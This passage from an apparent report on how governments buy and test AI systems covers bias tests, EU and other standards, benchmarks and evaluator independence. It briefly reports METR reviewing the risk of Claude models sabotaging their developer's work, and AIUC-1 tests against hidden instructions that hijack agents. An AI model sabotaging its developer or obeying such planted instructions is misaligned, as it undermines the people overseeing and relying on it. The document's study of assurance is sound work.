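Many critics accept that a public buyer should care about bias. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that it was hard to criticise testing models for bias. She worried that officials could label content they dislike as "ideological" and then refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the final GSA clause still left officials a little room to "force the hand of a vendor", but much less than the earlier drafts had.

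The order's wording gives some support to this worry. DEI is the only dogma it names, and all three of its examples concern race, sex or gender. A benchmark built from those examples would detect a slant in one direction but miss a slant in the other. Paired prompts partly fix this because each pair tests both directions, but whoever writes the pairs still chooses the issues.

Brookings, a think tank, asked in a commentary what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. Part of the answer is in the order's own definition of DEI, which includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex. The benefits agency could therefore still check whether its system makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. But the definition also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and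 systemic racism. If an employee asks a model to explain unconscious bias, the exception for judgments that users ask for probably covers the answer. It is less clear whether the model may bring up the idea itself while summarising complaints about a benefits office.

For the Pentagon, the main objection is that much military work has no agreed measure of objectivity. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* accepted that military AI needs accurate facts, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. Testers can later score some assessments of intentions against what happened. If a model gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, about 70 should happen. Testers can't score target recommendations this way, because the right ranking depends on what the commander wants to achieve and which risks to civilians he or she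 will accept.

### What a test can settle and what officials must decide

Testers can measure factual accuracy without settling a political argument when the facts are established. They can also measure whether a model helps equally with two requests, but someone must first decide that the requests deserve equal help. That decision is sometimes political, and if officials get it wrong, the principles of accuracy and equal help can conflict.

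Suppose audits find that fraud accounts for 3% of the agency's spending. One prompt asks why fraud accounts for most of the spending, and the other asks why it accounts for only a small part. Answering both in equal depth would be a fault, because the first prompt contains a false claim that a truthful model should correct. A paired test is well suited to the question of whether the agency should spend more on catching fraud, because the answer depends on priorities. Some questions fall between these two kinds, such as whether stricter checks deter honest people from claiming. If the studies conflict, someone has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the model to favour one answer.

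Officials also have to decide how many sides an issue has, and whether a government chatbot should argue about policy at all. They could ask it to present the main positions, to explain only the current law or to decline. Each choice can be even-handed but needs its own scoring guide. A model that declines both requests in a pair would fail under one guide and pass under another.

There is no obvious pass mark either. The agency based its 2% limit for wrong letters on the cost of mistakes, but it has no comparable figure for an uneven pair. Allowing 10% of pairs to be uneven is a choice that elected officials may want to change. The agency could make that choice easier to defend by having people from opposing parties write the pairs together, publishing the scoring guide in advance, and releasing old pairs after replacing them.

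"Unsolicited ideological content" would be easier to test for if the agency counted only political opinions in answers to questions that didn't ask for any. If a claimant asks how many jobs she must apply for each week, a reply that adds "these rules are unfair" would count, and so would one that adds "these rules rightly discourage laziness". Graders might still disagree about words such as "strict", but they would disagree far less than if they had to identify dogmas.

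For its letters, the agency can avoid most of these disputes by testing whether claimants' politics affect the replies they receive. It could take 200 real letters and make two versions of each, one praising the government's benefit reforms and one attacking them, with the same facts about the claimant's job and income. Both replies should give the same deadline, payment and right of appeal, in an equally polite tone. The caseworkers' existing reference answers would work for both versions.

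## What other governments and standards bodies require

Other governments also want evidence that AI systems work, but they accept different kinds. The European Union will require vendors of some systems to declare how accurate those systems are, the United Kingdom wants to develop a profession of outside checkers, and Singapore is helping to write tests that cover Singaporean law. China sets numerical pass marks for the content of a model's answers, but not for how well the model does a job. International standards cover how organisations manage and buy AI, and vendors sometimes cite compliance with them as evidence of quality.

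### Good management, good purchasing and good performance

Some speakers at GSA's public session in July proposed judging AI vendors against ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work, and auditors can certify that an organisation meets them.

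Suppose the vendor of a letter-answering system sets its own error limit at 10%. It tests every release, records that the latest one gets 8% of letters wrong, and has a manager approve it. An auditor could confirm all of this and certify the company, even though the error rate is four times the benefits agency's limit for sending letters unchecked.

IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from an international association of engineers, covers how public bodies buy AI systems, from defining the problem, through evaluating vendors and their products, to monitoring the contract. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) notes that purchasing reforms from IEEE and others emphasise structured documents and disclosure. A buyer could complete every stage and still choose a bad system because the buyer's test was too easy or gave accuracy too little weight, as Ontario's did for AI scribes.

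| | What someone examines | What the benefits agency learns |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's policies and records | Whether the vendor manages its AI work in an orderly way |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | The agency's own purchasing steps | Whether it has dealt with the main questions before signing |
| Performance test | Replies to a random sample of letters | How often the system is wrong |

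The certificate is still useful because a test covers only one version of a system, and a vendor that keeps good records and checks every update is less likely to make the next version worse. But the agency needs the test to find out whether the system is good enough.

Standards for measuring AI performance are less advanced than those for managing AI. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the major AI standards. In July 2026, it listed ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, as published, along with a standard for the auditors who certify companies against it. Standards for measuring performance in tasks such as classification, for evaluating language systems and for testing AI were still under development.

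### Declared accuracy in the European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closer to regulating performance itself. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life. The vendor must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. The Act sets no number and only directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

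The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory note to the Act, connects this with EU law on measuring instruments, which is meant to make trade fair. The comparison is limited because an AI system's accuracy depends much more on the work it is given than a scale's does. An inspector can check a shop's scale with a one-kilogram weight, and the result holds whether the shop sells apples or cheese.

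A system might get 0.5% of simple letters and 8% of complicated ones wrong. If only 5% of the vendor's test letters are complicated, the vendor can truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.1%. At the benefits agency, where 20% of letters are complicated, the same system is 98% accurate. In an appeals office where half are complicated, it is about 96% accurate.

Article 13 of the Act reduces this problem by requiring vendors to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy. The agency should still ask how many letters the vendor tested, how it chose them and what it counted as an error. It can then write the declared figure into the contract and check it on its own letters.

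Article 15 may not cover the agency's system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but it might not include a system that sorts letters and drafts replies for a caseworker. US agencies face a similar question when they decide whether a system is "high-impact".

### The standard that would define accuracy

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 15 leaves open. If a vendor follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that its system meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten subjects, including accuracy. It also asked for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

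| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission first asks for standards, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After the bodies miss that deadline, it sets a new one ten weeks away, which they also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC take emergency measures, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems |
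| August 2026 | A separate project for an accuracy standard begins |
| October 2026 | The EU recognises the first standard, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to listed uses, such as deciding on benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |

The emergency measures included assigning a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measures weren't enough to keep the original timetable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the late standards among the reasons compliance was harder than expected. The EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the rules for listed uses would have applied.

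By late October, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only harmonised standard, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. It covers the vendor's governance, documentation and control of its systems over time, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), had an annex matching the two standards. EN 18286 changes little for a buyer who wants to know how often a system is wrong, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". A vendor can already use the standard to show that it manages quality as the Act requires, but not that its system is accurate enough.

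DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, only 16 months before Article 15 first applies. The quality management standard took more than three years from the Commission's first request to publication. The accuracy standard may take less time, because the 2023 request already covered accuracy and the drafters can presumably build on earlier work.

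The planned standard will contain terms, requirements and guidance for AI systems in general, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is therefore unlikely to set error limits, because no single limit would suit both benefits letters and tumour scans. It could more usefully require vendors to report the mix and number of cases they tested and the uncertainty of the result. Buyers could then tell whether a declared 99% was likely to hold for them.

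Outsiders can't easily follow this work because drafting projects are confidential, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters to public buyers too, because the drafters' choices will shape what vendors have to tell them.

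If the standard is late again, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will still apply, and each vendor will have to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate". The Commission can write common specifications when standards bodies fail to produce standards.

Public buyers in the EU can use the Commission's voluntary model contract clauses for AI. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version largely turns the Act's duties into promises to the buyer, including one on accuracy, and leaves the parties to fill in the levels and metrics. The clauses don't cover acceptance, payment or liability, which belong in the main contract. The benefits agency could enter its 2% error limit in the clauses, but it would have to write the acceptance test, and what happens if the system fails, into the main contract itself.

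### Outside assurance in the United Kingdom

The UK government published guidelines for buying AI in 2020. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies poverty and development, mentions them in its post *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. The think tank finds that key guidance of this kind is more than five years old and largely predates large language models. Advice to define the problem first is still good, but buyers in 2020 didn't need to know how to grade large numbers of free-text replies.

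UK central government departments also have to publish records of important algorithmic tools. The record for GOV.UK Chat lists the metrics its team used, so other buyers can see how the team measured quality. The publishing requirement doesn't set a minimum score.

The UK government has put more effort into third-party assurance, in which an outside firm checks an AI system or the way an organisation manages it. In 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms selling such services in the UK. They employed about 12,600 people and added about £1 billion to the economy. The department thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government and industry removed barriers to growth. To reach that size, the market would have to grow by nearly 19% a year.

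These figures are a poor measure of demand for performance tests. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, which also covers risk assessments, audits of paperwork and legal compliance advice. A firm could earn all its assurance revenue by helping vendors prepare for ISO/IEC 42001, without grading any AI answers.

In September 2025, the department published a plan to make assurance more trustworthy. It decided to start with a code of ethics for the people who do the work and a description of the skills they need, because it considered the standards too immature for certifying assurance methods or accrediting firms. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A buyer could eventually hire a qualified checker, but would still have to tell the checker which letters to use and how many errors to allow.

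### Singapore's test of its own law

Singapore's government offers free testing software and runs a voluntary programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, that connects organisations using AI with specialist testers. One participant, Resaro, describes in *Grounding Legal Research* how it independently tested LawNet AI, a finished research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law.

The government has also helped to write a benchmark for the models inside such products. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed an agreement with Scale in July 2026, and in November the two released SG-LegalClarify, which tests models on Singapore law. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) explains how it works.

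Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions in ten areas of law, including employment, property and crime. They left necessary facts out of 760 of them, then wrote a second version of each of those with the facts included, making 1,860 scenarios. For example, a user might ask what penalty they face for speeding without giving the type of vehicle, their speed or their existing demerit points, all of which affect the answer. The model can question a simulated user before it answers. This tests whether it asks for missing facts, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't test.

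The experts also wrote 12,546 grading criteria, which cover whether the model identifies the legal issue, recalls the right rule, applies it to the facts and reaches the right conclusion. Three AI models grade the answers. The researchers chose these models by comparing their grades with those of human experts.

Without web search, the best of 19 models met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria and the average was 53.8%. With web search, the best score rose to 77.8% and the average to 63.0%. An answer that meets nine out of ten criteria could still give the wrong penalty, so these scores don't show how many questions the models answered correctly. The announcement doesn't give scores for human lawyers, so it is hard to tell how far the models fall short of the people they might assist.

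The results on missing facts are easier to apply. Without web search, the models asked no question in about 39% of the scenarios that lacked a fact, and asked an unnecessary one in about 28% of the complete scenarios. Suppose a system with the same error rates handles 1,000 letters to the benefits agency, 300 of which lack a necessary fact. It would answer 117 of those 300 without asking for anything. It would also ask 196 of the other 700 claimants unnecessary questions, so just over half of the people it questioned would already have supplied everything.

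Even in the runs with web search where a model asked about every missing fact, it reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time. It was wrong 32.1% of the time and gave no conclusion in the rest. The agency should therefore score the model's questions and its final answer separately, so it knows which to fix.

Sehwag argues that governments need such tests because a model that does well on international benchmarks may do badly on local law. Singapore's law grew out of English common law but has its own statutes, so a model could easily apply the wrong country's rule. The argument is plausible, and even with web search the models met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the right rule. But the same models might do just as badly on English law. Matched questions about both countries, graded the same way, would show whether local law is the cause.

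A Singapore agency has a good reason to use the benchmark because it has to apply Singapore law. Web search raised scores by about nine points on average, so the scores with web search are relevant only if the agency's product will have it too.

### China's pass marks for content

China has set numerical requirements, which the US and the EU have avoided doing. In February 2024, its national committee on cybersecurity standards published basic security requirements for generative AI services. Companies use them to assess a service before offering it to the public. A national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

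Under the 2024 requirements, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including threats to state power, discrimination and commercial misconduct. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and a set that it should answer. In a sample of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

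The pair of refusal limits is good test design, even if one objects to the censorship it serves. A model that refused everything would meet one limit but not the other. The benefits agency similarly measures both the urgent letters its system misses and the letters it refers needlessly.

A model can meet all of these limits and still get a benefit payment wrong, because the questions test whether content is permitted, not whether the model does its work well. A tender that awarded points for passing would therefore reward compliance with content rules. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, also assesses AI products. As with any certificate, a buyer offered one from the institute should ask which version of the product it tested and on which tasks.

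### Countries with little capacity to test

All of these approaches depend on someone having the money and skill to check a vendor's evidence, which many public bodies lack. Agencies often buy off-the-shelf AI without that expertise, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. The problem is worse in poorer countries, where the Center for Global Development describes governments inundated with pitches and officials under pressure to keep up. Public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries totals about $5.4 trillion a year, or 13% of GDP on average, though AI is still a small part of that.

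The think tank distinguishes three situations that need different evidence. If a government buys a finished product, it can ask for earlier results and test the product itself. If it hires a company to build something, there is nothing to test yet, so it has to judge the company. It would probably learn more from a small paid trial, in which two or three companies attempt the same piece of the work, than from a list of past clients. If nobody sells what it needs, it can try to create a market, for example by offering a prize for the best result on a common task and scoring every entry the same way.

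Shared tests could help most with finished products. Suppose a ministry wants a $200,000 chatbot that advises farmers, and a good test costs $90,000 to write. Few ministries would spend 45% of the purchase price on a test. If ten ministries shared the cost, each would pay $9,000, or 4.5%.

As with US agencies, the saving depends on how much of the work is the same for each ministry. If each ministry also needed $20,000 of its own questions on subsidies, planting dates and local languages, it would pay $29,000 in total, still less than a third of the cost of a separate test. Tests borrowed from rich countries are worse value because many existing assurance tools may not suit developing countries, as Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) points out.

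Evaluators also need to agree on what they are testing. For the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), 30 experts from fields including computer science and economics agreed on a common set of practices. The playbook separates four questions: whether the system performs as intended, whether people use it, whether it changes what they think or do, and whether their lives improve.

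A chatbot can do well on the first question and poorly on the others. If 1,000 farmers can use the chatbot, 400 do, and half of those act on its advice, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95% would lead ten more farmers to act on correct advice. Persuading another 100 farmers to use it would lead 45 more to do so, if accuracy stayed at 90% and half of the new users acted on the advice. A ministry that tested only accuracy would probably spend its money on raising accuracy, even though increasing use would help more farmers.

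The think tank leaves open whether governments should write benchmarks into their contracts. Benchmarks might let a government switch vendors as AI improves, but they may change too quickly. If so, it could be better to reward companies for their ability to keep improving. Basing a long contract on a public benchmark would be risky because models may reach near-maximum scores within a year. A ministry could instead tie the contract to a fresh sample of farmers' questions each season, graded by local experts using the same scoring guide. It would have to pay those experts every year and would need the right to move its data and test questions to another vendor.

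## Who should do the testing

Once the benefits agency has written its test, someone has to run it and report the result honestly. The agency could accept the seller's own results or use an evaluation firm, a government laboratory or an independent auditor, and each option has advantages the others lack.

| | Access to the system | Knowledge of the agency's work | Cost to the agency | Speed | Freedom from interest |
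|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Complete | Usually little | Low | Can test every version | Profits from a good result |
| Evaluation firm | Whatever the contract allows | Learns from the agency's staff | High for each test | Days or weeks | Depends on its owners and other clients |
| Government laboratory | Sometimes before release | Stronger on security than on benefits | Low, because taxpayers pay | Probably a long queue | Sells nothing, but has political masters |
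| Independent auditor | Private records as well as the product | Usually little | Low if the seller pays | Slow | Strict rules, but the seller often pays |

Whoever runs the test, the agency's own caseworkers still have to supply the letters and reference answers.

### The seller

The seller knows its system best. It can read the hidden instructions and logs, repeat its tests after every change and spread the cost over all its customers. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) calls in-house evaluation "the new competitive differentiator". A company does have to test its product constantly to improve it.

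But the seller also decides which results to show, and employees who find a fault may feel pressure to keep quiet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts, and two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

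Some industries accept sellers' declarations only under certain conditions. For many products sold in the EU, the manufacturer declares that the product is safe, but it must test against recognised standards, keep the records and accept legal responsibility. High-risk products also need an outside check. The benefits agency could treat a vendor's accuracy claim the same way, by asking to inspect the test records and making the vendor pay if the claim is false.

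### What sellers disclose when governments ask

The best evidence on sellers' own reports is an April 2026 study of the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about an AI product. The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the form to help public bodies question sellers. The Coalition now has more than 600 public bodies as members and keeps a public registry of completed forms. It mainly checks the forms for completeness, not accuracy.

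Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). They used a scoring guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, but only 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

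Twenty-one forms had no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric, such as word error rate, without a number. Other vendors gave a score but didn't describe the test. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If that test had 50 questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. With 1,000 questions, the range would be 88% to 92%. One vendor, asked about performance, said its product cut report-writing time by 70–90%, which doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

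None of the results came from a public dataset. That isn't necessarily a fault, since private questions guard against contamination.

The officials wanted different things from the forms. A city finance specialist didn't care how a product worked, only how it solved the problem. Another official always looked for the training data, because they thought the technology put women and people of colour at greater risk. Officials and vendors said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers, and agencies often relied on certificates for security or management instead. Some officials still found incomplete answers useful for starting a conversation. One remembered a vendor that had given an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us".

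Vendors had their own reasons for leaving things out of the form. Many treated it as advertising, and some worried that competitors could get their answers through public-records laws. Those that built on another company's model often couldn't describe its training data because they had never seen it.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the forms to start a discussion, but to get technical evidence from audits, pilots or tests. The vendors in the study had joined a voluntary disclosure scheme, so other vendors may reveal even less. But the scores measure what vendors wrote, and a vendor that left a box blank may still have a good product.

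The Coalition could get better answers by replacing its open question about performance with short questions about which version the vendor tested, which cases it used and how many errors the system made. Vendors might also write more if they could answer confidentially, but then other buyers would learn nothing from the answers.

### A paid evaluation firm

Few agencies could justify hiring specialists and buying software to test a single purchase, but an evaluation firm already has both. It can also test competing products in the same way, which no seller can do credibly. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* describes the company as independent and says it runs all its own evaluations, so a developer can't just submit a flattering score.

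Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that the US government "depends too heavily on frontier model builders" to assess and disclose the risks of their own models. It says that developers control what gets tested and what the government learns, and that laboratory tests miss weaknesses that hostile users find later. Scale wants the government to choose which risks to test for, outside evaluators to write and run the tests, and developers to provide early access to their models. It says this would need no new law, and cites its work with the US government's AI testing centre since February 2025 as an example.

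Scale sells evaluations, so it would benefit from a system in which outside evaluators are "the backbone". Its argument is about national security, but its complaint about disclosure also applies to ordinary purchases, and the FactSheet study supports that complaint. Its proposed remedy is less convincing because it would make the government depend heavily on firms like Scale, which have their own interests.

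The most obvious conflict of interest arises when an evaluator also sells training data to developers. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from one developer, and the benefits agency pays it $90,000 for a test that includes the developer's model. The firm would need more than 55 such tests to replace the revenue from that developer. The firm might also be tempted to exaggerate a model's weaknesses so that it could sell the developer data to fix them. A firm that builds applications, as Scale does, has a reason to find that off-the-shelf products aren't good enough.

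The agency can check cheaply whether the firm has reported too few errors. Suppose a system gets 60 of 1,000 letters wrong, but the firm reports only 20 errors. Then 40 of the 980 replies the firm passed are wrong. If a caseworker regrades 100 of the 980, at a cost of about $400, she will probably find about four errors. The firm may simply have graded carelessly, but the agency would know not to trust the reported error rate.

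### When an AI company buys the evaluator

In June 2025, Meta, which develops its own AI models, invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on more powerful AI. Days later, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale. OpenAI said it had started winding this work down before the deal because it needed more specialised data. Metz also cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop working with Scale.

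Scale replied that it was still independent. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, said Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information. Scale keeps each customer's data separate, and outside security firms test its systems. Wang stayed on Scale's board but would take no part in daily management and would have to withdraw from matters that posed a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, then Scale's interim chief executive, said Meta had "no preferential access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

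These safeguards mostly protect secrets. They address OpenAI's or Google's worry that Meta might see their plans, but not a buyer's worry that Scale might grade a Meta model generously. Meta has been a customer since 2019 and now owns nearly half the company, so Scale has a financial reason to keep it happy even if Meta never asks for a favour. That doesn't show that Scale has favoured Meta's models. But if one of the agency's candidates used a Meta model, the agency would be wise to hide the models' names from Scale's graders or hire another firm.

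In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used those tools. OpenAI planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. Open-source code is a useful safeguard because any buyer can inspect the scoring and run the tests itself. But OpenAI can now decide which features to build first, and it has little reason to help customers compare its models with its rivals'.

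Six months later, the testing firm Haize Labs was also acquired. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reports that the buyer, Beacon, will use the firm's testing and monitoring across 45 software companies. Those companies may get better products, but the firm may have less time for outside customers. An agency's contract with an evaluator should therefore require notice of any change of owner and let the agency end the contract and keep its test cases and past results.

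Evaluators can also depend on developers without changing owners. Arena's customers include the AI labs whose models it ranks. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the benchmark, and later admitted that it should have been more open. It also kept some problems from OpenAI so that it could check the company's results, a safeguard that is more useful to buyers than the disclosure.

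### A government laboratory

A government laboratory has no product to sell and doesn't need to win a developer's next contract. It can also work with secret information, so it is the natural choice for testing whether a model could help an attacker. The US testing centre and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get.

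The main difficulty is capacity. Brundage and colleagues say the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that the US centre has much less. Governments also struggle to match private salaries. If testing one product took two people one month, 100 people could test 600 products a year, or about one for each member of the GovAI Coalition. The staff would then have no time left to test for dangerous abilities, which are their main concern.

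Government laboratories also depend on developers. In the US and UK, they have gained access to models before release mainly through voluntary agreements, and outside testers of all kinds often get only a few days or weeks to test. Public testers can also face political pressure. A laboratory may find it awkward to fail a popular product when its ministers have promised to put AI in every department. In the US, it might also have to judge whether a model is politically neutral.

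A government laboratory is therefore more useful to the benefits agency for shared tests, such as checking whether a model leaks personal data, than for a test on the agency's own letters.

### An independent auditor

An evaluation firm runs the test its client orders. An auditor gives outsiders an opinion on whether a company's claims are true, and has to follow rules that limit its ties to that company. To check those claims, it may need records that customers don't normally see. For example, it could check whether a vendor that reports 98% accuracy ran its test five times and reported only the best result.

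The main campaigner for such audits is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it wants to make outside audits of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". AVERI studies and promotes auditing but doesn't do audits itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for two years' work. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which sells certification and would gain if more buyers demanded it, and employees of leading AI developers.

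Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, where outsiders test a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, and Kahn describes this level as good enough for an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all advanced AI and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

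Outside review of AI developers' safety work has been limited so far, and in each of these examples the developer chose to cooperate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that two Claude models would sabotage the company's work. METR also read the full version of a safety document so it could say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download.

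These reviews concern safety, and AVERI wants safety audits to go further. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss AVERI's case for auditing whole organisations instead of single models. A good audit of a developer would give the benefits agency some confidence in the developer's security and honesty but, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would not provide an error rate for the agency's letters. Kahn reports that Brundage expects large business customers to demand audits partly to learn whether models work as promised. To learn that, they would also need to ask the auditor to check the vendor's performance figures.

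There are also few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay within the 15% limit, and at least ten for the 10% limit. There may not be that many leading developers willing to pay, so an auditor might also have to work for ordinary vendors.

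### Certification linked to insurance

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025, wants insurance to motivate careful testing. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents. Insurance Journal (2025) compares it to SOC 2, a widely used report by outside auditors on how a company protects its customers' data.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes a standard with more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an auditing firm it has approved collects evidence and writes the report. The audit takes place once a year, with new technical tests every quarter. Schellman was the first approved auditor. LRQA, another assurance firm working with the standard, says the quarterly tests involve thousands of simulated attacks and cover problems such as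 invented answers and hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

Early users include UiPath (office automation), Intercom (customer service) and ElevenLabs (AI voices). ElevenLabs used its certificate to get insurance for its voice agents, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". The argument for linking them is that an insurer sees what goes wrong and can make vendors fix it. But AIUC wrote the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns more when more vendors pass. Its founders reply that AIUC would lose money if certified agents failed.

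That incentive is real but limited. Suppose AIUC earns $60,000 a year from certifying and insuring an agent, and would have to pay $1 million if the agent caused a serious loss. If a weak agent has a 3% chance of causing such a loss each year, the expected payout is $30,000, so certifying it is still profitable. AIUC would expect to lose money only if the chance were above 6%. The incentive is also weaker if other insurers carry the risk, and ElevenLabs said that "leading insurers" had provided its cover.

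Insurance also misses harm that never leads to a claim. A benefits claimant who loses $200 because of an error in a letter is unlikely to sue, so a system could make thousands of these mistakes without costing the insurer anything.

A buyer should also read the scope of a certificate carefully. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to have certified, with which tools and data. A vendor could get its telephone assistant certified and mention the certificate when selling its letter-writing system. Zeltser advises buyers to find out what the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

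### When the tested company pays

In older industries, companies that pay for their own assessment have sometimes given the assessor a reason to be lenient. The energy company Enron, for example, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A strict audit could have lost Andersen both fees, and Andersen sometimes had to judge work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit and created a body to inspect auditors. Its inspectors still often find auditors following checklists mechanically and overlooking details.

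Credit ratings have a similar weakness. Companies that borrow money pay the agencies that rate their debt, and Zeltser notes that this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He sees the same danger in AIUC-1, because vendors choose their auditors and the auditors want repeat business.

AI buyers do have one advantage over investors, who can't repeat a company's audit and may not discover for years that a rating was wrong. The benefits agency can compare an evaluator's figure with its own weekly checks within a month or two. If the evaluator reports a 1% error rate and the agency repeatedly finds 4% and shares its findings, other agencies can learn to distrust that evaluator.

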